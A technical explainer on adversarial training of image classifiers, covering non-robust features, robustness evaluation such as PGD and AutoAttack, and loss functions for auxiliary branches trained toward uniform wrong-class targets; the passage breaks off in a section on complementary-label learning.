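# Training auxiliary outputs on the wrong classes to absorb non-robust features in adversarial training

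## Adversarial training and non-robust features

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each of K classes. Changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier return a wrong class with high confidence. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, developers generate these examples against the network as it learns and train it to classify them correctly. The method works, but networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on unmodified images. One explanation is that attacks exploit fragile patterns that are also informative, so a network that stops using them loses information. Some researchers have tried to reduce these mistakes by giving the network an extra output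 for the fragile patterns and training that output on the wrong classes.

### The training objective and the measurement of robustness

Adversarial training is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write it as

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

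Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $y_i$ is the true label of image $x_i$, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. $S(x_i)$ is the set of images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$. The inner maximisation finds the image in that set with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the network labels even that image correctly.

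Most work in this area uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allows an attacker to change each colour value by at most 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

The inner maximum has no formula, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

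At each step, the attack computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the permitted set (the projection $\Pi$). Huang and colleagues train with ten steps of 2/255. Ten steps in one direction would move a pixel by 20/255, so clipping is needed to keep it within the permitted set. They also use TRADES, a common variant of the objective that adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The weight $\beta$ on the penalty controls how much clean accuracy the developer gives up for robustness.

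Researchers also use the same attack to test networks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and bound. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy within that bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. AutoAttack, the standard test, therefore combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one untargeted and one aimed at particular wrong classes. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Square randomly alters square patches of the image and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

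The four attacks can give very different accuracies for the same model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for a face classifier with a privacy defence called MID, at a perturbation bound of 0.031 (about 8/255). Accuracy was 88.8% under Square alone, 16.9% under FAB, 0.9% under each PGD version, and 0% under all four together.

The opposite failure is gradient masking, in which a defence looks strong because it makes gradients uninformative, for example by flattening the loss around each image or by adding an operation that gradients pass through badly. PGD then misses adversarial examples that still exist, so measured robustness rises. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists several defences whose robustness even AutoAttack overestimated. A network whose layers keep only their largest activations scored 18.50%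 under AutoAttack, but 7.40% after evaluators used one restart of the untargeted version of PGD and 30 restarts of Square. Another, built around a differential equation, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% once evaluators added adversarial examples made against a different network. The leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation loop at inference because, as Huang and colleagues note, attacks tailored to such defences frequently break them. A gain under PGD-20 alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness for a method that changes a network's outputs or its loss.

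### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The vocabulary of fragile features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They work with two classes, labelled $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, and call any function $f$ from images to real numbers a feature, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label on average:

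$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$, meaning that its correlation with the label becomes negative under attack. A feature whose correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.1 is still robust, while one that falls to −0.2 is non-robust because it becomes evidence for the other class. The definition also depends on the permitted perturbations, so a feature can be robust at 4/255 and non-robust at 8/255. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe et al., 2026) uses a looser definition for more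 than two classes, in which a non-robust feature of class c is one that correlates with some other class after the attack.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real photographs by training a network on relabelled images. For each training image, they picked a target class t, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier returned t, and stored the perturbed image with the label t. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with images such as a picture of what is plainly a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

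With target classes chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. The training labels were unrelated to the images' original classes, so whatever the network learned about classes such as dogs and cats must have come mostly from the perturbations.

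"Mostly" is needed because perturbations can also shift robust features slightly towards the target. An analysis by Gabriel Goh, which Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that this leak accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. Their second version of the experiment is less affected by the leak because it chooses the target from the true class by a fixed rule, so that every dog becomes, say, a cat. Robust features then predict the training labels very well but indicate the wrong class on the test set. A network that relied on them would do worse than chance, yet the trained network got 43.7% on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second, which is well below the original 43.7% but still more than three times chance.

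### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether it is a dog's ears or a faint texture that happens to be common in pictures of dogs. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features such as the texture. The inner maximisation perturbs the image so that the feature becomes evidence against the true label. This raises the loss, so training reduces the weight the network puts on the feature. The network then has less information for classifying clean images, where the feature still predicts the label.

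Ilyas and colleagues analyze this for two classes of Gaussian data. As the attacker is allowed larger perturbations, adversarial training still learns the correct class means but learns a distorted covariance, and the classifier becomes less sensitive along certain directions even though they help to separate the classes. By contrast, they also describe a data distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training does not find it. How much accuracy a classifier must lose to become robust therefore depends on the data.

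Mouton and colleagues measured how much accuracy adversarial training loses on clean images, using five sets of medical images and a perturbation bound of 4/255. For each set they trained one network normally, one with TRADES, and one on relabelled adversarial examples, as in the random-target experiment. They report balanced accuracy, which averages over classes so that common classes do not dominate. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the normal network scored 88.55% and the adversarially trained one 76.08%. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, they scored 82.90% and 72.60%. The network trained on relabelled examples, and so only on non-robust features, scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks scored between 57% and 74% across the five sets, while the others fell to practically zero.

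Adversarial training is also a harder optimisation problem and may fit the robust features less well, so these gaps don't measure only how useful the fragile features are. But the relabelling result shows separately that the fragile features carry a lot of information.

Non-robust features are informative only as long as the images resemble the training data. When Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network did better on four of the five datasets, scoring 45.78% against 24.89% on PathMNIST and 60.90% against 27.72% on OctMNIST. A hospital with several different scanners might therefore prefer the adversarially trained network, despite its lower accuracy on clean images.

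### Adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature

Not every adversarial example fits this account. In a reply to the 2019 paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained the same way. When he relabelled these examples and trained a new network on them, it did not learn to classify clean images, apparently because the perturbations contained nothing to learn. Ilyas and colleagues accept the construction and reply that they had claimed only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability.

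Crawford and colleagues call the examples without useful features "adversarial bugs" and have tried to count them. Their method relies on the observation that networks of the same design learn much the same predictive patterns even when trained from different random starting points. They train four copies of the attacked network and compare the copies' average output on an image before and after the attack. They calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, and divide it by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack also fools the copies, while a score near 0 means it fools only the attacked network.

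For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.10 at a bound of 1/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255, so at the larger bound successful attacks nearly always use predictive features. For an adversarially trained network, the share at 8/255 was 36.6%, and it dropped to 3.5% only at 32/255. These shares depend on the chosen threshold, and with 0.01 instead of 0.10, the 36.6% becomes 9.0%. Crawford and colleagues also think there is no sharp line between examples that use predictive features and those that don't. Still, an output designed to absorb predictive but fragile features can absorb little from low-scoring examples, and these may be a substantial minority of the attacks that still succeed against a robust network at the usual bound of 8/255.

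Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only the features that a robust network uses, and found that ordinary training on it produced some robustness. In the version by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on such a set kept 42.2% accuracy under PGD at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most of the attacks that succeeded at 8/255 used non-robust features, even though the training set was meant to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, and that what counts as a feature depends on how a network processes the image. If they are right, a training method cannot simply separate non-robust features from robust ones.

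### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8/255. The robust figures come from AutoAttack, except the MixedNUTS figure, which comes from a version adapted to that defence. WideResNets are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer.

| Classifier | Extra training images | Clean | Robust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
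| Adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 55.27% | Huang and colleagues |
| The same, with features aligned to a diffusion model | none | 89.18% | 57.71% | Huang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-94-16, first on the leaderboard | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| ViT-B/2, aligned to a diffusion model | 50 million synthetic | 95.13% | 72.03% | Huang and colleagues |
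| MixedNUTS, a robust and an ordinary network combined | 50 million synthetic | 95.19% | 69.71% | RobustBench |

The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, and its top entry still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings. Much of the progress has come from training on synthetic images made by diffusion models. A method that changes only the loss or the outputs is more fairly compared with entries that don't use extra images.

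On clean images, the ordinary network in the table's first row is only about a point more accurate than the leaderboard's first network, and the last two networks in the table slightly surpass it, but it is old and fairly small. Bunzel (2026) compared the robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture in *VanillaBench* and found a mean gap in clean accuracy of 7.59 percentage points, or 7.92 points for the 41 models with an exact match. The ten most robust models average 93.65% on clean images, and the best undefended classifier reaches 99.50%.

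### A separate output for the fragile features

MixedNUTS gets its clean accuracy by keeping a whole non-robust network beside the robust one. The designs that concern us here try something cheaper inside a single network, usually with an auxiliary branch: an extra part with its own output and its own loss, which developers often remove after training. The main branch makes the prediction. In outline, the training loss on an adversarial example $x'$ is

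$$L_{\text{main}}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}\big(q(x'), \text{wrong classes}\big)$$

where $p$ is the output of the main branch, $q$ that of the auxiliary branch, and $\lambda$ a weight. The auxiliary target may be all the wrong classes equally (a uniform wrong-class target), or the likeliest of them. Other designs add a dummy class to the output layer to receive the adversarial examples.

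The reasoning behind this follows from the relabelling experiment. In an adversarial example, the robust features still point to the true class, while the non-robust ones point to a wrong class. An output trained to predict wrong classes can use the non-robust features, and the hope is that the main branch can then rely on the robust ones. It is less clear why this should restore clean accuracy. If accuracy falls because informative features are discarded, moving them to a branch that takes no part in the prediction discards them too. Any gain would need another explanation. Perhaps the main branch learns the robust features better when it no longer has to fit the non-robust ones.

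## Loss functions that spread probability over the wrong classes

To train an auxiliary branch on the wrong classes, developers need a target distribution and a loss that measures how far the branch's output is from it. For an image with true class $y$, the uniform wrong-class target $u$ is

$$u_y = 0, \qquad u_k = \frac{1}{K-1} \ \text{ for } k \ne y$$

On CIFAR-10, the target for a photograph of a dog is 0 for "dog" and 1/9 for each of the other nine classes. Below, $p$ stands for whichever output developers train toward $u$, even if it comes from an auxiliary branch. The network computes $p$ from K raw scores, called logits, with the softmax function:

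$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raising one logit lowers the probability of every other class, and no probability is ever exactly 0. All logarithms are natural.

Three possible predictions for the dog photograph show how the losses differ:

- **Undecided:** 0.1 for each of the ten classes.
- **Confident and right:** 0.9 for "dog" and about 0.011 for each other class.
- **Confident and wrong:** 0.1 for "dog", 0.82 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the other eight.

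### Forward KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution fits another, and its value depends on the order of the two. The forward version puts the target first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = \sum_k u_k \log\frac{u_k}{p_k} = -\log(K-1) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne y}\log p_k$$

The true class drops out of the sum because its target is 0. It still affects the loss, since any probability it takes is lost to the wrong classes. To separate this effect from the rest, let $\hat p_k = p_k/(1-p_y)$ be the probability of wrong class $k$ after renormalising the wrong classes to sum to 1. Then $\log p_k = \log(1-p_y) + \log \hat p_k$, and substituting this gives

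$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = \underbrace{-\log(1-p_y)}_{\text{true-class term}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\hat u\,\|\,\hat p)}_{\text{evenness term}}$$

where $\hat u$ is the uniform distribution over the K−1 wrong classes. The true-class term is 0 when the true class has no probability and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 1. The evenness term is 0 when the wrong classes are equally likely and grows without limit as any of them approaches 0.

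This is a special case of a formula that Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022) derived in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* for training a small network to copy the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The term for the wrong classes has a weight of one minus the teacher's probability for the true class. A teacher that gives the true class a probability of 99% therefore gives this term a weight of 0.01, while $u$ gives it a weight of 1. Zhao and colleagues replaced this weight with separate constants for the two terms, and *Rethinking Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2025) builds on the same split. A developer could also weight the two terms separately when using $u$. Without the evenness term, any output that gives the true class zero probability would minimize the loss.

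The distillation results also suggest that a teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes contain useful information about which classes resemble each other. The uniform target $u$ contains none of this information. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, one small network reached 72.50% accuracy without a teacher, 73.63% with the full distillation loss, and 74.26% with only the wrong-class term added to ordinary training.

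The gradient is simple. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the target probabilities sum to 1, the loss equals a constant minus $\sum_k u_k z_k$ plus $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - u_k$$

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gives the same gradient formula for cross-entropy with any target and notes that each component lies between −1 and 1, so this holds even when the loss is very large. When the target is uniform over the wrong classes, gradient descent always lowers the true-class logit, at a rate of $p_y$. It also lowers the logit of any wrong class with a probability above 1/(K−1) and raises the other wrong-class logits.

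Only the true-class term contributes to the gradient on the true-class logit. The evenness term adds $\hat p_k - 1/(K-1)$ to the gradient on the logit of each wrong class $k$. *DeepKD* (2025) uses the corresponding separation in distillation to treat the gradients of the two terms differently.

The forward KL is 0.105 ($-\ln 0.9$) for the undecided prediction and 2.303 ($-\ln 0.1$) for the confident right prediction. The evenness term is 0 in both because the wrong classes are equally likely. The confident wrong prediction has a forward KL of 1.918, the sum of 0.105 from the true-class term and 1.813 from the evenness term. For a picture of a dog, the loss for a confident "cat" is therefore 83% of the loss for a confident "dog".

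For the confident right prediction, the gradient of the loss is 0.9 on the "dog" logit and −0.1 on each of the others. For the confident wrong prediction, it is 0.1 on "dog", 0.709 on "cat" and −0.101 on each of the other eight, so training mainly lowers the "cat" logit. This is a problem for a branch meant to absorb non-robust features, because an attack that changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat" adds features of cats, and the branch gets a high loss if it uses them to predict "cat".

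### Reverse KL divergence

With the prediction first, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{u_k}$$

The term for the true class is $p_y\log(p_y/0)$, which is infinite whenever $p_y$ is above zero. Softmax always gives the true class a positive probability, so the loss is always infinite and has no gradient.

This problem does not arise when the target is uniform over all K classes, because that target has no zeros. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) compares both directions of KL divergence for that case. Forward KL gives label smoothing, which trains the network toward a slightly softened label, and reverse KL gives a penalty on confident predictions. *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) expands the formula to show that reverse KL is a constant minus the entropy of $p$, so minimising it just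 spreads the probability out.

For the wrong-class target, the remedy is to give the true class a small probability $\eta$ and each wrong class $(1-\eta)/(K-1)$. The loss against this smoothed target $u^\eta$ is finite:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u^\eta) = p_y\log\frac{p_y}{\eta} + (1-p_y)\log\frac{1-p_y}{1-\eta} + (1-p_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat u)$$

The minimum is now at $p = u^\eta$, so the true class keeps a probability of $\eta$. Changing $\eta$ also changes the relative losses of different predictions. With $\eta = 0.01$, the undecided prediction has a loss of 0.144, the confident right one 3.821 and the confident wrong one 1.686. With $\eta = 0.0001$, the losses are 0.596, 7.964 and 2.137. Lowering $\eta$ therefore raises the loss of the confident right prediction from 2.3 to 3.7 times that of the confident wrong one, although the two targets are nearly identical.

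The gradient on each logit is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u^\eta)}{\partial z_k} = p_k\left[\log\frac{p_k}{u^\eta_k} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u^\eta)\right]$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, the logarithm for the true class and the divergence both approach $\log(1/\eta)$, so their difference approaches zero. With $\eta = 0.01$, the gradient on the true-class logit is 0.611 at $p_y = 0.9$ but only 0.011 at $p_y = 0.999$ (with the remaining probability spread evenly). Under forward KL, it would be 0.999. Smoothing keeps the loss finite, but the loss is still nearly flat for the predictions furthest from the target.

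### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $m = \frac{1}{2}(u+p)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(u,p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, and it needs no smoothing because $m$ is positive wherever $u$ or $p$ is. Since $m_k$ is at least half of $u_k$, the ratio $u_k/m_k$ is at most 2, so $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,m)$ is at most ln 2. The same bound holds for $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693. It reaches that value only if the two distributions don't overlap, which here would mean $p_y = 1$. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) shows that, for distributions over two outcomes, KL can go to infinity as a probability in the second distribution goes to zero, while Jensen–Shannon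 stays finite.

The undecided prediction has a divergence of 0.036, the confident right one 0.526 and the confident wrong one 0.385. But because the loss cannot rise above 0.693, it must level off as it approaches that value. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{JS}(u,p)}{\partial z_k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_k\left[\log\frac{p_k}{m_k} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)\right]$$

For the true class, $m_y = p_y/2$, so $\ln(p_y/m_y)$ is always $\ln 2$. As $p_y$ approaches 1, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$ also approaches $\ln 2$, and the gradient vanishes. The gradient is 0.108 at $p_y = 0.9$ and 0.0035 at $p_y = 0.999$, where it is almost 300 times smaller than under forward KL. If a branch initially assigns very high probability to the true class, training with Jensen–Shannon will be slow to change it.

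Weak gradients on badly fitted examples can be useful when some labels in a dataset are wrong, because a bounded loss limits the influence of a mislabelled image. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Englesson and Azizpour, 2021) uses the divergence for this purpose. According to the paper, earlier losses designed for noisy labels converge slowly and can underfit the data. An auxiliary branch benefits less from a bounded loss, because its targets are deliberately wrong and the developer wants the branch to fit them.

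Englesson and Azizpour use a weighted version, with weight $\pi$ on the target and $1-\pi$ on the prediction in both the average and the sum. After rescaling, their loss approaches cross-entropy as $\pi$ goes to 0, and half the sum of the absolute differences between target and prediction as $\pi$ goes to 1. They prove this for ordinary labels. With $u$ as the target, the limit as $\pi$ goes to 0 is forward KL, so a small $\pi$ brings back the strong gradients.

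### Complement entropy

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Complement Objective Training*, introduced a quantity that concerns only the wrong classes. Complement entropy is the entropy of the renormalised wrong-class probabilities, averaged over the images in a batch. For one image it is

$$H(\hat p) = -\sum_{k\ne y} \hat p_k \log \hat p_k$$

Training maximises it. The highest possible value is $\log(K-1)$, when all the wrong classes are equally likely, and the shortfall from this value is itself a divergence:

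$$\log(K-1) - H(\hat p) = \mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat u)$$

Maximising complement entropy is thus the same as minimising reverse KL over only the wrong classes. This divergence is finite because $\hat u$ has no zeros, and it resembles the evenness term of forward KL with the two distributions swapped.

Complement entropy contains nothing like the true-class term. The true-class logit cancels out of $\hat p$:

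$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j\ne y}e^{z_j}}$$

The gradient on the true-class logit is therefore zero. The undecided prediction and the confident right one both have the maximum complement entropy of 2.197, although the first gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9. The confident wrong prediction has a complement entropy of 0.485, which is 1.712 below the maximum.

Flattening the distribution over the wrong classes can even raise the probability of the true class. The gradients on the wrong-class logits sum to zero, so if training could move each logit freely in small steps, it would bring all the wrong-class logits to their mean and leave the true-class logit unchanged. Starting from the confident wrong prediction, this would lower the "cat" logit a lot and raise the other eight wrong-class logits slightly, and the probability of "dog" would rise from 0.1 to 0.405. In a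 real network the logits share weights and would move differently, but nothing in the loss prevents the true class's probability from rising.

Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want the true class to stand out. For each batch, they first update the network to reduce ordinary cross-entropy, then update it again to raise complement entropy divided by K−1. Training takes about 1.6 times as long. On CIFAR-10, average test error fell from 7.56% to 6.99% for ResNet-110, but only from 4.40% to 4.34% for WideResNet-28-10, a stronger network. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, ResNet-50's error fell from 24.7% to 24.4%.

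Chen and colleagues also tested robustness with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one large step along the sign of the gradient. The error of ResNet-110 under attack was 52.72%, compared with 62.23% after ordinary training. However, the attack on the new network followed the sum of the cross-entropy and complement-entropy gradients. They suggest that the added gradient may push the perturbation away from the direction that causes errors, and a real attacker could leave it out. When they transferred examples from a ten-step attack on an ordinary network, the error was still 84.36%, compared with 88.00% after ordinary training. Adversarial training achieves much greater robustness.

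In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019) plotted the loss for three classes and found a flat valley wherever the two wrong classes have equal probability. They removed the valley by multiplying the loss by a power of the true-class probability.

Chyou, Su and Hsu (2023), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model*, flatten the wrong-class logits for a different purpose. They found that PGD can easily raise a wrong-class logit in an ordinary network, and concluded that the network had learned unnecessary features that indicate what an image is not. Their loss puts the wrong-class logits of all images in a batch into one softmax and uses forward KL to pull the result toward a uniform distribution. Like complement entropy, it leaves out the true-class logits, but it also equalises the wrong-class logits between images.

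After this training, attacks move the wrong-class logits very little and mostly work by lowering the true-class logit, so an unusually low top logit suggests an attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Chyou and colleagues detected 95.1% of PGD examples while wrongly flagging 2.5% of clean images. They used standard attacks, and one that also tried to keep the logits in their normal range would be a harder test. Chyou and colleagues aim to remove the fragile features from the network rather than collect them in an auxiliary branch.

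### The losses compared

The table gives the loss for each of the three predictions, then the gradient on the true-class logit when the true class has probability 0.9 or 0.999 and the wrong classes share the rest equally. The complement-entropy row gives the shortfall from the maximum, so lower is better in every row.

| Loss | Undecided | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Gradient at 0.9 | Gradient at 0.999 |
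|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.105 | 2.303 | 1.918 | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| Reverse KL, exact target | infinite | infinite | infinite | none | none |
| Reverse KL, $\eta = 0.01$ | 0.144 | 3.821 | 1.686 | 0.611 | 0.011 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.036 | 0.526 | 0.385 | 0.108 | 0.0035 |
| Complement entropy | 0 | 0 | 1.712 | 0 | 0 |

Forward KL is the most natural choice for the uniform wrong-class target. It needs no smoothing, and its gradient is largest when the output assigns the most probability to the true class. Complement entropy would need an extra term such as $-\log(1-p_y)$ to have the same minimum.

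### Other targets

Most of the alternatives differ from $u$ in how much probability they give the true class. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) and *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) both define label smoothing as a target with $1-\alpha$ on the true class and $\alpha/(K-1)$ on each of the others. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary label, and a small value such as 0.1 gives the usual form of label smoothing. With ten classes, $\alpha = 0.9$ gives the uniform distribution over all ten, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the uniform wrong-class target.

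The same formula affects the true class differently depending on $\alpha$. The gradient of forward KL on the true-class logit is $p_y - (1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, training raises the probability of the true class whenever it is below 0.9, while with $\alpha = 1$ training always lowers it. Results for label smoothing, including the reports of its use as a defence against attacks cited in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, are therefore weak evidence about wrong-class targets. The original version in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* can't produce $u$, because it mixes the label with a distribution that does not depend on the image, usually the uniform one over all K classes, so the true class never gets less than any other. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) also considers negative values of $\alpha$, which move the target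 away from $u$, with more than 1 on the true class and less than 0 on the others.

The case of two classes makes the change of direction explicit. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) rewrites the smoothed loss, with $\varepsilon$ on the wrong class, as

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(t) + \varepsilon\log(2+2\cosh t)$$

where $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy and $t$ is the logit, with its sign chosen so that positive values favour the true class. The second part is symmetric and simply discourages large logits in either direction. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$ the ordinary loss disappears, and beyond that its coefficient is negative. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula reduces to $\log(1+e^t)$, which is the cross-entropy for the flipped label.

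A similar formula holds for K classes. If $H(t,p)$ is the cross-entropy of $p$ against a target $t$, $v$ the uniform distribution over all K classes and $e_y$ the ordinary label, then

$$H(u,p) = \frac{K\,H(v,p) - H(e_y,p)}{K-1}$$

With ten classes, the loss for training toward $u$ equals 10/9 of the loss for training toward a uniform output minus 1/9 of the ordinary classification loss. The subtracted term pushes the output away from the true class, but this push is fairly small and shrinks as the number of classes grows. An output that is uniform over all K classes has a forward KL of $-\log(1-1/K)$, which is 0.105 for ten classes, 0.010 for a hundred and 0.001 for a thousand. On ImageNet, a branch could therefore nearly satisfy the wrong-class target by returning the same uniform distribution for every image.

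A target that is uniform over all K classes trains the model to give every class the same probability. It contains no information about the image's class, so developers use it where no class applies. *Memory-Efficient Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation* (2024), for example, trains a classifier toward it on images that seem to belong to none of the known classes. The uniform wrong-class target depends on the image's class, so it is different for dogs and cats.

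A single hard wrong label puts all the probability on one wrong class $w$, with the loss $-\log p_w$. The confident wrong prediction has a loss of 0.198 if $w$ is "cat" and 4.605 if $w$ is "truck". If the developer picks $w$ at random from the wrong classes each time the image comes up, the average loss is the cross-entropy against $u$, and the average gradient is $p_k - u_k$, as with forward KL. The target output is then the same, but training is noisier. If the developer always picks the wrong class with the highest predicted probability, the branch learns to give the confident answers that the uniform target discourages.

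The next table gives $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,p)$ for the same three predictions.

| Target, with K = 10 | Undecided | Confident and right | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the nine wrong classes | 0.105 | 2.303 | 1.918 |
| Hard wrong label, "cat" | 2.303 | 4.500 | 0.198 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.758 | 0 | 1.939 |
| Uniform over all ten classes | 0 | 1.758 | 1.632 |

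### Complementary labels

The uniform wrong-class target also appears in research on cheap data labelling. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) studies training sets in which each label names a class the image does not belong to. These labels are easier to collect than ordinary ones because a worker can answer "Is this a cat?" faster than they can pick the right class from a long list. If the answer is no, the image gets the complementary label "cat".

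If the complementary label is equally likely to be any of the K−1 wrong classes, then its distribution for an image with true class $y$ is $u$, the uniform distribution over those classes. Training a network to predict complementary labels with ordinary cross-entropy would therefore train it toward $u$, one random label at a time.

Ishida and colleagues want the opposite result, a classifier that finds the true class. They proved that one can estimate the ordinary classification loss without bias from complementary labels alone, provided the loss meets a symmetry condition. Softmax cross-entropy does not meet it. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, removed the condition. If $\ell(k)$ is the loss for predicting $p$ when the label is $k$, their loss for a complementary label $\bar y$ is

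$$\bar\ell(\bar y) = -(K-1)\,\ell(\bar y) + \sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell(j)$$

Averaging over the K−1 possible values of $\bar y$ turns the negative part into minus the sum of the losses for the wrong classes. These losses cancel with the same terms in the positive sum, leaving $\ell(y)$, the ordinary loss for the true class. A model can therefore learn the true classes from wrong labels alone, which affects what an auxiliary branch can learn from $u$.

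They are much less efficient, though. In the 2017 experiments, a linear classifier trained on complementary labels for handwritten digits reached 95.2% accuracy with three classes but only 57.2% with ten, since ruling out one class in ten gives little information about the right one. Another problem is that the negative part of the 2018 loss can push the estimated loss below zero. This happened with a linear model on the same digits after around 100 passes through the data, and its test accuracy began to decline at about the same time. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) criticises this family of estimators for the same weakness.

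An alternative that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2018 keeps softmax cross-entropy and converts the network's output into a prediction of the complementary label. Under the uniform assumption, the probability that an image gets the label $\bar y$ is $(1-p_{\bar y})/(K-1)$. The loss is then

$$-\log(1-p_{\bar y}) + \log(K-1)$$

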